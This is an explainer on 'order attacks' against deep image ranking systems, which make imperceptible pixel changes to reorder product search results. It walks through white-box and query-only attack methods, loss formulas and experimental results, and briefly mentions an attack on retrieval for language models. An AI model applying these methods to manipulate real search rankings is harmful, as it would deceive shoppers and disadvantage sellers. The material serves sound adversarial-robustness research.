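# Order attacks on deep ranking systems: how small changes to an input reorder search and recommendation results

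## How ranking models order results, and what an order attack changes

An order attack is a small change to the input of a search or recommendation system that puts selected results in an order chosen by the attacker. Suppose a shopper uploads a photo of a desk lamp to a shopping site, and the site returns a page of similar lamps, with competing products A, B and C in first, second and third place. Someone then alters the photo before the site receives it, by an amount too small for the shopper to see. All three products still appear on the page, but C is now first and A is third. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) defined this attack in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* and argued that this reordering can shift sales because a product's position affects how often people click on it.

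The attack targets a deep ranking model, a neural network that orders items by how well they match a query or a user. The query is whatever the user searches with, in this case the photograph of the lamp. The candidates are the items the site may return.

### From images to a sorted list

A deep ranking model turns every image into an embedding, a fixed-size list of numbers that works like the coordinates of a point. The query and candidates become points in the same space, and the model sorts the candidates by their distance from the query, nearest first. Many models also scale every embedding to length one, so that all points lie on the surface of a sphere. Sorting by straight-line distance then gives the same order as sorting by angle (cosine similarity).

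Training arranges the points. A common method uses triplets of images: an anchor, a positive that matches it (another photograph of the same product, for instance) and a negative that does not. The penalty for one triplet is

max(0, β + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative))

where d is distance and β is a fixed margin. With β at 0.2, a positive at distance 0.5 and a negative at distance 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. Once the negative lies at least 0.2 further away than the positive, the penalty is zero. After many such adjustments similar images should lie close together. The formula only covers the images in the training set, however. It contains no term for copies of those images that someone has altered on purpose.

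A space with two dimensions is enough to show how an order can change. Put the query at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1.1) and C at (−3, 0), and then move only the query:

| Query at | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.00 | A, B, C |
| (0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 0.90 | 3.01 | B, A, C |
| (−1.5, 0) | 2.50 | 1.86 | 1.50 | C, B, A |

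A step of 0.2 swaps A and B and leaves C third. The swap happens at about 0.095, where the query is equally far from A and B. Bringing C to the front takes a much longer step because C started much further away. A long step also changes the query's distance to everything else in the catalogue, so unrelated items may enter the top of the list. Items at nearly equal distances from the query are therefore the easiest to reorder without disturbing the rest.

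### How a faint change in pixels moves an embedding

The attacker can move the query's point only by changing the image's pixels, and this change is called a perturbation. The budget, written ε, is the most that any one pixel value may change. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Models usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, which is why researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. The smallest possible budget is 1/255, a single step. Zhou and colleagues used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 in their main experiments on order attacks, and they describe a perturbation of 16/255 as relatively visible.

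The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why this matters using a single linear unit, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each change increases the unit's output, and the total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of values.

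A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the budget is 1/255, the perturbation moves the output by about 5.9. Random noise of the same strength pushes the output up about as often as down, so it typically moves the output by only about 0.015. This is why a model can handle ordinary camera noise well and still fail under a perturbation that is no stronger.

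Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. Measurements on ranking models support this. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to push embeddings as far as possible from their starting points, in any direction. On a dataset of online product photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and an undefended model, the average shift was 1.685. The embeddings lay on a unit sphere, where two points can be at most 2 apart and points at right angles are 1.41 apart. Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is a correct match, fell from 62.9% to zero.

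Small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with only 784 values each, were harder to move, with an average shift of 1.314 even at a budget of 77/255. Zhou and colleagues say attacks probably work better on the product photographs partly because those images have more input values and the dataset is more difficult. An order attack can often succeed with a much smaller shift than these, but the shift must be in the right direction.

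Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive to small changes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, scores as a very strong match for a given phrase. Those images varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while natural photographs of one kind of scene varied along roughly 20. The matching images varied along at least as many dimensions when the phrase was random letters. A region that fills so much of the space of possible images will lie close to almost any image.

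*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a perturbation can exploit the overlap. The paper presents this explanation as a complement to older ones, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of the problem as an open area of research.

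In newer models, an image's embedding can still fail to match what the image shows. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a blank white image, changed one value at a time at random, and kept a change only if it brought the embedding closer to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts per target, the images still looked like white canvases with a few coloured dots. Yet with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the chosen target came first among 1,000 short text descriptions in 94.1% of cases. With the image-only model DINOv3, where the 1,000 targets were averages of real photographs, the chosen one came first in 85.8% of cases.

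These edits changed fewer than 1% of the values, but each change could be as large as the scale allows. The result is therefore evidence about embeddings in general, but little evidence of how far a faint change to a real photograph would move one. Text queries have a related weakness, even without an attacker. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that adding a full stop to the end of a query can change which results CLIP returns.

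### Absolute rank and relative order

An item's absolute rank is its position in the whole list. Relative order concerns only a chosen set of items, and records which of them comes before which, wherever the set stands. In the lists below, A, B and C are the chosen items and each "o" is any other item:

- A B C o o o (the original list)
- C B A o o o (new order, same three places)
- o o o A B C (same order, lower places)
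- o o o C B A (new order, lower places)

In the second list, the attacker has reversed the order of the three items, but they still fill the first three places. In the third, all three have dropped three places and kept their order. The reversal changes some individual ranks, since A moves from first to third, but the group's average rank stays the same. An attacker who measures success only by that average would see no difference between the first list and the second.

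Almost all attacks published before 2021 targeted absolute rank. Many tried to make a search return wrong results, which pushes good matches down or off the list. Others raised or lowered particular items. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) could move a catalogue photograph nearly to the top or bottom of the list for a given query by changing pixel values by no more than about 1% of their range. The order attack instead aims to change the order within the chosen set while keeping the set near the top.

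### What the attacker can alter and observe

Attacks also differ in which input the attacker alters. A query-side attack changes the search input, as in the lamp example, so it affects only searches made with the altered picture. In the two-dimensional example, it moves the query and leaves A, B and C in place, so one perturbation has to produce all the required changes in distance. An item-side attack changes an item in the catalogue, such as a product photograph. This moves only that candidate, but the change applies to every later search.

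Whether an attacker changes a candidate or the query usually depends on which one they can access. A seller can edit the photographs of their own products. Someone who intercepts a shopper's picture on its way to the site can edit the query, and so can someone who publishes a prepared picture for shoppers to search with. Attacks on the query are particularly at risk of being noticed. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2020 that a perturbed picture of a lamp may bring up shelves and toasters, because the query's point has moved too far from the lamps. They added a term to the attack that penalises this drift.

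An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as access to the images. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the distances. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and study the results, which may be only a list without scores.

An attacker can try to get round this limit by computing the perturbation on their own model and hoping that it transfers to the target. In the same 2020 experiments, an item-side perturbation moved an image of a handwritten digit from the middle of the list to the top 2.1% on the network used to compute it, but only to the top 31.3% on a different network. Transfer therefore works to some extent, but much of the effect is lost. An attack that aims for an exact order has less room for error than one that only moves an item up the list.

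Search services also return only the top N results, where N is called the visible range. The number of candidates whose order the attacker wants to set is k. If a service returns 50 results and the attacker wants to rearrange five of them, N is 50 and k is 5. All five have to stay in the top 50. If one drops lower, the shopper no longer sees it, and a black-box attacker cannot tell how far it has fallen.

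### Measuring agreement between two orders

An attack on order can partly succeed, so researchers need to measure how close the resulting order is to the one the attacker wanted. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the two orders on every pair of items. The orders agree on a pair if they both rank the same item higher. τ is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

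The orders 1-2-3-4-5 and 1-5-4-3-2 contain the same ten pairs of items. Item 1 comes first in both, so its four pairs agree. The six pairs among items 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all reversed, so τ is (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2. Zhou and colleagues use this rearrangement to illustrate the order attack, with five products that start as A-B-C-D-E and should end as A-E-D-C-B. Measured against the attacker's target order, the original list scores −0.2 and a completely successful attack scores 1.

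When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the desired order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in that order. If the target order is chosen at random, τ averages 0 before the attack, which means 50% of the pairs already match. The baseline for judging order attacks with random targets is therefore a τ of 0.

The measure has two limits for search. It gives every pair the same weight, so swapping the first two results changes the score as much as swapping the last two, although a seller would care far more about the first swap. It also needs a position for every item, but a shortened list doesn't show the position of an item that has fallen outside the visible range.

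## Setting an order with full access to the model

Zhou and colleagues first tested the order attack under white-box conditions, where the attacker has full access to the model. Even then, the cap on pixel changes and the positions of the candidates in the embedding space limit what the attacker can do.

### The attack as a search problem

The attack starts from a query image q, a set of k chosen candidates c1 to ck, and a target order, written as a permutation p of the candidates' numbers. With five candidates, p = [1, 5, 4, 3, 2] means that c1 should come first, followed by c5, c4, c3 and c2. Formally, the order attack is the search for a perturbation r that produces the target order when added to q. Every value in r must be between −ε and ε, and every value of q + r must be between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

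Because the model sorts by distance, the target order is a chain of inequalities:

d(q + r, c1) < d(q + r, c5) < d(q + r, c4) < d(q + r, c3) < d(q + r, c2)

The list itself is a poor guide for the search because it changes in jumps. A slightly better perturbation usually leaves every item in the same place. Distances change smoothly, so Zhou and colleagues turned the chain into a quantity built from distances. They split it into pairs, one for every two candidates, which makes k(k − 1)/2 pairs in all. Five candidates have 10 pairs, ten have 45 and 25 have 300. Each pair contributes

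max(0, d(q + r, earlier) − d(q + r, later))

where "earlier" is the candidate that the target order puts first of the two. A pair that is already the right way round contributes nothing, and a pair that is the wrong way round contributes the gap between its two distances. The sum over all pairs is the relative-order loss.

Each contribution is the triplet penalty used in training, without the margin β. Training adjusts the network's weights, but the attack keeps them fixed and adjusts the image instead.

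In the two-dimensional example above, the query at (0, 0) has distances of 1.00 to A, 1.10 to B and 3.00 to C. If the attacker wants the order C, B, A, all three pairs are in the wrong order. The gaps are 1.90 for C and B, 2.00 for C and A, and 0.10 for B and A, which add up to a loss of 4.00. Moving the query to (−1.5, 0) gives the order C, B, A and a loss of zero.

The search minimises a loss based on distance gaps, but Kendall's τ counts pairs, so a step can improve τ while making the loss worse. For example, moving the query to (0, 0.2) puts B ahead of A, which corrects one pair and raises τ from −1 to about −0.33. But the loss rises slightly, to about 4.09, because C is now further behind B than before.

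### Searching within the budget

To find a perturbation with a low loss, Zhou and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeats one small step:

new r = clip(r − η × sign(gradient of the loss))

For each value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Computing it requires the model's weights, so this version of the attack needs full access. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the same amount, η, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear unit applied the same rule in a single step. Here the attacker recomputes the gradient after each step, because a real network is not linear and the best direction changes as the image changes.

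The clip operation then enforces the limits, so once a pixel value has moved by the full budget, further steps in the same direction have no effect. Zhou and colleagues ran 24 steps with η set to 1/255.

The search starts with r at zero. Some attacks on image classifiers start from random noise instead, but Zhou and colleagues warn against this for order attacks because the noise can push the query's embedding far from its original position. The method must then pull the embedding back, and it may get stuck.

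### Keeping the chosen items near the top

The relative-order loss does not limit how far the query moves. In the two-dimensional example, a query at (−10, 0) is 7.00 from C, 10.06 from B and 11.00 from A. The order is C, B, A and the loss is zero, as it was at (−1.5, 0). But in a real catalogue, moving the query that far would fill the top of the list with unrelated items.

Moving the query away from the candidates can even make the target order easier to reach. Each pair of candidates divides the space into two sides, one nearer to each candidate. The target order holds only where the correct sides of all the pairs overlap. Close to a group of similar candidates, the boundaries lie near one another and this overlap may be very thin. Further out it often widens, like a slice of cake towards its outer edge. A search that minimizes only the relative-order loss can therefore end up far from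 the candidates.

Zhou and colleagues countered this with a second term from their 2020 work on absolute rank. The term compares each chosen candidate c with every item x in the catalogue and adds up

max(0, d(q + r, c) − d(q + r, x))

An item that lies closer to the query than a chosen candidate adds to the total, so lowering the total moves the chosen candidates up the list. In 2020 the formula served both to raise selected items and to penalize drift by holding some of the query's original best matches in place. In the order attack the chosen candidates are usually the original best matches, so one term both raises them and limits drift.

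The complete loss is

relative-order loss + ξ × top-of-list term

where ξ is a weight that the attacker sets. The second term takes no account of the order within the chosen set, and the first takes no account of where the set stands in the list. They often pull in different directions. In the curves that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the search improved the order at even-numbered steps while the chosen items slipped down the list. At odd-numbered steps it brought the items back up and lost a little of the order.

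### Orders that no query can produce

Some target orders are impossible whatever the budget. Suppose c2 lies exactly halfway between c1 and c3 in the embedding space, and the attacker wants the order c1, c3, c2. The query would then have to be further from c2 than from either of the others. For any query point, however, the distances satisfy

d(q, c2)² = ½ d(q, c1)² + ½ d(q, c3)² − ¼ d(c1, c3)²

The squared distance to c2 is the average of the other two squared distances minus a positive amount, so it cannot be larger than both, and c2 is never the furthest. This rules out two of the six possible orders of three items. The closest available order is c1, c2, c3, which has two of its three pairs right and a τ of 0.33.

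Three different points on a sphere never lie on one straight line, so this exact case cannot arise in models that scale every embedding to length one, but a similar one can. If c2 lies halfway along the arc between c1 and c3, it cannot be the furthest of the three from any query within 90 degrees of both c1 and c3. Only a query far from the candidates could rank c2 last, and such a query would probably retrieve unrelated items.

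When a model has hundreds of dimensions and the attacker chooses only a few items, an order should rarely be impossible to produce. Some query point produces each order as long as no chosen item's point is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. However, the allowed change to the query may be too small to reach that point, or the point may be too far away to keep the items near the top.

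An attack that puts nine out of ten pairs in the right order may have come as close to the target order as the geometry allows, but it would count as a failure under a simple success rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported the average τ.

### The experiments and the choice of weight

Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on two sets of product images. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes such as T-shirts and dresses. Stanford Online Products contains about 120,000 photographs of 23,000 products listed on eBay. They trained a small three-layer network on Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, on Stanford Online Products. Neither model had any defence against attack. The test images of each dataset served as the catalogue, which held 10,000 pictures for Fashion-MNIST.

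Each setting had 10,000 trials. In each trial, the researchers picked a random test image as the query, took its first k results as the chosen candidates, and picked a random target order for them. Reordering all k results is harder than reordering a few of them, because an attack that sets the whole order also sets the order of any smaller group. The researchers treated the entire list as visible, so the score they report, τ_S, equals Kendall's τ.

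They also recorded the mean rank of the chosen candidates, counting first place as 0. Before an attack, the mean rank is 2.0 for the first five results, 4.5 for the first ten and 12.0 for the first 25.

The weight ξ made a large difference to both measures. These results are for five candidates and a listed budget of 4/255:

| Weight ξ | Fashion-MNIST: τ | Fashion-MNIST: mean rank | Stanford Online Products: τ | Stanford Online Products: mean rank |
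|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.561 | 27.2 | 0.932 | 973.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 22.7 | 0.658 | 89.8 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 18.3 | 0.640 | 48.1 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 9.1 | 0.634 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 0.274 | 4.9 | 0.596 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 3.2 | 0.448 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 2.8 | 0.165 | 2.9 |

Without the second term, the attack on Stanford Online Products put nearly 97% of pairs in the wanted order, but the five items ended up hundreds of places down the list, where a shopper would never see them. With a very large weight on that term, the items stayed near the top, but their order was close to random.

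The published paper lists 973.9 under a budget of 4/255, but the appendix to Zhou and colleagues' longer version gives 973.9 for 2/255 and 1,780.1 for 4/255. The matching figure for Fashion-MNIST is the same in both versions, and the appendix values rise steadily with the budget, so the published number probably comes from the wrong column. If so, the τ of 0.932 beside it probably belongs to 2/255 as well. Whether the correct figure for 4/255 is 973.9 or 1,780.1, the items are far outside a page of 50 results.

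For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the weight ξ to 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on Stanford Online Products, aiming to keep the mean rank below 25, half of a 50-item page, in most settings. A weight of 1,000 was higher than necessary for five items on Stanford Online Products. A weight of 100 would have kept the mean rank at 7.5 and put about 80% of pairs in the wanted order, compared with 72% at 1,000. The main results for five items on that dataset therefore understate what the attack can do. For 25 items, a weight of 1,000 was too low, and the mean rank stayed above 25 at every budget.

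### How much of the order the attack achieved

With the weights fixed, the main results were as follows:

| Items (k) | Budget (ε) | Fashion-MNIST: τ | Fashion-MNIST: mean rank | Stanford Online Products: τ | Stanford Online Products: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/255 | 0.286 | 4.5 | 0.396 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4/255 | 0.412 | 9.1 | 0.448 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 8/255 | 0.548 | 12.7 | 0.476 | 4.2 |
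| 5 | 16/255 | 0.599 | 13.4 | 0.481 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2/255 | 0.184 | 7.4 | 0.263 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 16/255 | 0.399 | 17.4 | 0.398 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 2/255 | 0.063 | 16.1 | 0.125 | 31.2 |
| 25 | 16/255 | 0.149 | 19.4 | 0.200 | 25.4 |

For five items on Fashion-MNIST, a budget of 2/255 gave a τ of 0.286, meaning 64.3% of pairs were in the wanted order. Chance would give 50%, so the perturbation gained about 1.4 of the ten pairs on average. At 16/255, eight of the ten pairs were in the wanted order. Over 10,000 trials, the attack beat chance by a wide margin, but on average it left part of the order wrong.

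On Stanford Online Products, the smallest budget put 70% of pairs in the order the attacker wanted, and a budget eight times as large raised that only to 74%. An attacker who wants to keep the change invisible therefore loses little on this dataset by using the smallest budget.

Longer lists were much harder to control. With 25 items on Fashion-MNIST, even the largest budget gave a τ of only 0.149, meaning that about 172 of the 300 pairs were in the intended order, compared with 150 by chance. One perturbation has to order all of these pairs by moving a single point, and a movement that corrects one pair often puts another in the wrong order.

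Mean rank can also hide a failure. Five items with a mean rank of 13.4 could be spread over the first 25 places, or four could hold the first four places while the fifth has dropped to position 61, too low to appear on a 50-item page. The average across trials has the same weakness, since a few very bad trials can raise it.

The poor results for 25 items may be partly due to the search method. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, studied a similar attack on image classifiers, which give every class a score. The attacker picks several classes and tries to make them the highest-scoring ones, in a chosen order. The goal is again a chain of inequalities, but between scores instead of distances, and the last chosen class must also outscore every class that wasn't chosen.

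Earlier attacks of this kind used a loss much like the top-of-list term, and Paniagua and colleagues show how it can destroy an order that is already correct. In their example, the target order is 2, 3, 1 and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three chosen classes are in the right order, but class 4 ranks above them. The loss pushes class 4 down and the chosen classes up without regard to their order, so the next ranking may be 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, with the chosen classes at the top but in reverse order. The second term in Zhou and colleagues' attack also ignores order, which fits the back-and-forth pattern in their curves.

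Paniagua and colleagues dropped that kind of loss. At each step they calculated the smallest change to the network's internal features that would satisfy every inequality at once, then adjusted the pixels to move the features in that direction. This method set orders of up to 20 classes, while the best earlier method often failed completely beyond ten.

The numbers do not apply directly to search, because a classifier has a fixed set of classes (1,000 in these tests) and the attack limited the total size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel. Still, the comparison suggests that a τ of 0.149 may not be the most an attacker could achieve with 25 items.

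### Why tightly clustered embeddings are harder to reorder

As the allowed change to the input grew, the chosen items moved further down the list on Fashion-MNIST but slightly closer to the top on Stanford Online Products. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how close together each model places similar images.

Fashion-MNIST has 10,000 test images in only ten classes, and the images within a class look alike, so their embeddings form dense clusters. Stanford Online Products has about five photographs per product, and its embeddings are more spread out. A query that moves a short distance through a dense cluster passes many items, which changes the list a great deal. The same movement through a sparse region passes few items, so the attacker can reorder the chosen items while the rest of the list changes little.

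The trade-off figures support the claim that Fashion-MNIST is the harder case. At a budget of 4/255 and a mean rank of 4.9 on both datasets, the attack reached a τ of 0.274 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.448 on Stanford Online Products, which means it put about 64% and 72% of pairs in the intended order. These results do not show that clustering is the cause, because the experiments also used different networks and image sizes, and Stanford Online Products images give the attacker far more pixel values to change.

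Zhou and colleagues also blame the step size. They argue that the search cannot move the query in steps smaller than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary image file. A larger budget does not help, because it increases the total change allowed without making the steps smaller. In the loss curves for Fashion-MNIST, the top-of-list term rose sharply and then levelled off with a budget of 4/255, and it did much the same with 16/255.

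That limit applies to a single pixel, however, and the sign rule changes nearly every pixel at every step. A search that changed fewer pixels at a time could make smaller movements in the embedding space. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from this search method rather than from dense clusters themselves.

### Whether the perturbation works on another model

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether order attacks transfer between models. They trained three network designs on Fashion-MNIST, each twice from different random starting weights. With five items and a budget of 4/255, the attack reached a τ between 0.268 and 0.412 on the networks used to compute it. When they gave the second copy of each design the same altered images, τ fell to between −0.003 and 0.016, which is no better than chance.

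This is a sharper loss than in their 2020 experiments, where a perturbation that raised a single item still had some effect on a different network. Zhou and colleagues believe that each training run produces its own arrangement of embeddings. Two models can place the same items near a query but at different distances, and those distances decide the order. An attacker who wants to set an order on an unknown model therefore has to get information from that model.

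## Setting an order when only the results list is visible

Most people who might want to reorder a shop's search results cannot see inside its model, but they can upload a picture, read the list of results, and try again with a slightly different picture. Zhou and colleagues identified four obstacles that rule out their white-box method here, and designed a version of the order attack that needs only the list.

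### Four obstacles

Without the network's weights, the attacker cannot compute the gradient. The attacker could in principle measure it by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the effect, but for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels this would take more than 150,000 queries at every step of the search.

Search services also rarely publish a similarity score beside each result. The relative-order loss adds up gaps between distances, which can't be calculated from the list alone. The list A, B, C looks the same whether C scores just below B or far below it.

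The list also stops after the top N results, so an outsider sees only a small part of the catalogue. The white-box attack kept the chosen items near the top by comparing them with every item in the catalogue, which an outsider cannot do.

Finally, the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. Services may cap the number, and a rapid series of searches can look like an attempt to overload the service. Zhou and colleagues limited each attack to 1,000 queries in most of their simulated tests.

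### A score computed from the list alone

To search for an effective change to the input, the attacker needs a score that rises as the list gets closer to the target order. *QAIR* (2021), an attack on image search that also sees only the top results, scores a change by how little the images returned after it overlap with those returned before. This works for an attacker who wants to ruin the results, but not for an order attack, which can succeed even when the search returns exactly the same images.

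Zhou and colleagues therefore adapted Kendall's τ to a cut-off list and called the result short-range ranking correlation, or τ_S. The attacker goes through every pair of chosen items and gives it a score:

- +1 if both items are in the list and in the wanted order
- −1 if both are in the list and in the reverse order
- −1 if either item is missing from the list

τ_S is the average of these scores, so it runs from −1 to 1. When all the chosen items are visible, it equals Kendall's τ.

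Suppose the target order for five products is A, E, D, C, B, and a search with the altered picture returns the first four in that order but B has dropped off the list. The four visible products form six pairs, which score +1 each. B belongs to the other four pairs, which score −1 each. τ_S is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

The penalty for missing items is necessary because an attacker could otherwise get a perfect score by pushing awkward items off the list. In this example, Kendall's τ for the four visible products alone is 1, although the attack has lost one of the five. Each further loss lowers the best possible score:

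| Chosen items still visible (of five) | Highest possible τ_S |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.8 |
| 1 or 0 | −1.0 |

Losing one item from a perfectly ordered set of k items lowers the score by 4/k. The drop is therefore much smaller for large sets, at 0.16 with 25 items compared with 0.8 with five.

As with Kendall's τ, a score of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the wanted order. The same score can occur when all five products are visible but four pairs are reversed, or when one product is missing and the other four are in perfect order. The difference would matter a great deal to a seller whose own product was missing.

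The penalty replaces the top-of-list term in the white-box loss, but it is cruder. An item can drop from first place to fiftieth on a 50-item list without penalty, then incur the full penalty if it drops one more place. The attacker also has no weight like ξ for balancing order against position.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) describes an attack on systems that retrieve text for a language model. The attacker wants the original passages to disappear, whereas a missing item is the worst outcome in an order attack. The score in *GraphRAG-LTM* also uses only observed ranks. A passage adds more to the score the higher it ranks and adds zero if it is missing, and the attacker tries to make the total as low as possible.

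### Climbing the score

The attacker can improve τ_S by submitting several slightly different versions of the picture and comparing the returned lists. If versions with a lighter patch in one corner tend to score higher than versions with a darker patch there, lightening that corner probably helps. With enough comparisons, a search method that has no information about the network can estimate which way to change the whole picture. It then changes the picture slightly in that direction, staying within the budget, and compares a new set of versions.

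The estimate is rough because the score changes in jumps. Five items form ten pairs, so τ_S can take only 11 values, and the attacker can't tell which of two versions is better if both return the same order. The worst case is a picture whose results no longer include any of the chosen items. Its τ_S is −1, and so is that of every similar picture, so the search has no direction to follow. Zhou and colleagues give this as a further reason not to start from random noise.

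The researchers tested five search methods on the models from their white-box experiments, this time with only the results list visible. Random search tries unrelated perturbations and keeps the best. Beta-Attack, their own variant of an earlier method, gradually favours the kinds of change that have scored well. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of trial pictures and moves each one towards the best found so far. Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) both estimate a gradient by comparing the results of random changes, and differ mainly in the kind of changes they use.

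With five chosen items, 50 visible results and a budget of 4/255, the average τ_S was as follows:

| Search method | Fashion-MNIST | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.316 | 0.216 |
| Beta-Attack | 0.359 | 0.233 |
| Particle swarm | 0.377 | 0.173 |
| NES | 0.426 | 0.283 |
| SPSA | 0.407 | 0.287 |

The two gradient-estimating methods did best on both datasets. Chance would put 50% of pairs in the wanted order, while NES reached 71% on Fashion-MNIST and SPSA reached 64% on Stanford Online Products. But random search achieved about three quarters of the best method's gain over chance on each dataset. When the top results are nearly the same distance from the query, many small changes will swap some of them, and an attacker who tries a thousand can keep the most useful one.

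On the product photographs, the searches used coarser perturbations, with far fewer separate values to choose. When the searches had to choose every pixel value separately, NES fell from 0.283 to 0.192 and SPSA from 0.287 to 0.176. Only particle swarm did no better with the coarser perturbations.

The first 100 queries produced most of the improvement. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with the whole list visible, NES reached a τ_S of 0.309 with 100 queries, 0.416 with 1,000 and 0.438 with 10,000, so an attacker limited to 100 queries would still have achieved about 70% of the gain from 10,000. Each attack took less than three seconds to compute on the researchers' machine. On a real service, network delays and query limits would probably take up far more time.

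### Comparison with full access

Losing access to the model weakened the attack less than one might expect. The next table compares the main white-box results with those of SPSA, again at a budget of 4/255 but with the whole list visible. Each cell gives τ and then the mean rank of the chosen items.

| Items (k) | Fashion-MNIST: white-box | Fashion-MNIST: SPSA | Stanford Online Products: white-box | Stanford Online Products: SPSA |
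|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.412, 9.1 | 0.407, 3.2 | 0.448, 4.9 | 0.284, 11.9 |
| 10 | 0.282, 10.9 | 0.400, 6.6 | 0.348, 11.2 | 0.325, 22.2 |
| 25 | 0.108, 17.6 | 0.236, 16.3 | 0.169, 28.2 | 0.229, 41.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, SPSA, which used only the results list, matched the white-box attack with five items and clearly beat it with ten and 25. It also kept the items nearer the top. On Stanford Online Products, the white-box attack did much better with five items and slightly better with ten. With 25 items, SPSA reached a higher τ but left the items further down the list.

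Access to the weights cannot make an attacker weaker, because someone who has the model can also run the list-only search on it. The white-box results on Fashion-MNIST must therefore understate what full access allows. One likely reason is that the white-box loss does not match τ. A single pair with a large gap can account for much of that loss, while the black-box search works directly on the count of pairs.

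### Why a larger change can do worse

A larger budget gives the attacker more freedom, and with the whole list visible the scores rose with the budget. With only 50 results visible, they sometimes fell. These are the results for five items on Stanford Online Products:

| Budget (ε) | NES, whole list: τ_S | NES, whole list: mean rank | NES, top 50: τ_S | SPSA, top 50: τ_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.254 | 3.4 | 0.247 | 0.241 |
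| 4/255 | 0.283 | 15.6 | 0.283 | 0.287 |
| 8/255 | 0.325 | 163.0 | 0.246 | 0.297 |
| 16/255 | 0.368 | 1,278.7 | 0.152 | 0.303 |

With 50 visible results, NES's score peaked at 0.283 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and fell to 0.152 at 16/255. It fell because a stronger perturbation moves the query further and can push items out of the visible results, and every pair that includes a missing item scores −1. When nothing kept the items near the top, they ended up more than a thousand places down the list on average with NES.

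This happens at smaller budgets when fewer results are visible. When the list showed only five results, any unrelated item that entered it pushed a chosen one out. NES then scored highest at the smallest budget, 0.185, and fell to 0.030 at the largest. On Fashion-MNIST, the chosen items moved much less, and their mean rank under NES was 46.3 even at 16/255. With 50 visible results, the score for five items kept rising with the budget, to 0.584.

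The fall is a weakness of the search method. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 16/255, so the best available result cannot get worse as the budget grows, and SPSA's score did not fall at 16/255. In the settings that Zhou and colleagues list, NES compared larger random changes than SPSA at the larger budgets. The changes NES compared grew with the budget, while SPSA's stayed small. This conflicts with their suggestion that SPSA copes better in difficult cases because it compares larger random changes, which help it escape from dead ends. A method that tries only small changes is less likely to lose the items from the list.

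The cut-off gives a platform little protection. If a large change to the input pushes items off the visible list, an attacker can make a smaller one, which is also harder to see.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger chosen set makes the attack harder, and most of their results agree. One exception is Stanford Online Products with 50 visible results and a budget of 2/255, where NES reached 0.314 with ten items but 0.247 with five. Ten items form 45 pairs, so τ_S can take 46 values, and a small change to the picture is more likely to change the score than with five. This finer scale may have helped the search more than the extra pairs hindered it.

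### Partial and complete success

An average τ_S of 0.3 or 0.4 could come from a few perfect orderings among many failures, or from many orderings that are partly right. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate set of 1,000 trials on each dataset and counted how often the attack produced the exact order. They used SPSA with five items, 50 visible results, a budget of 4/255 and up to 1,000 queries. The attack succeeded in 106 trials on Fashion-MNIST and 66 on Stanford Online Products.

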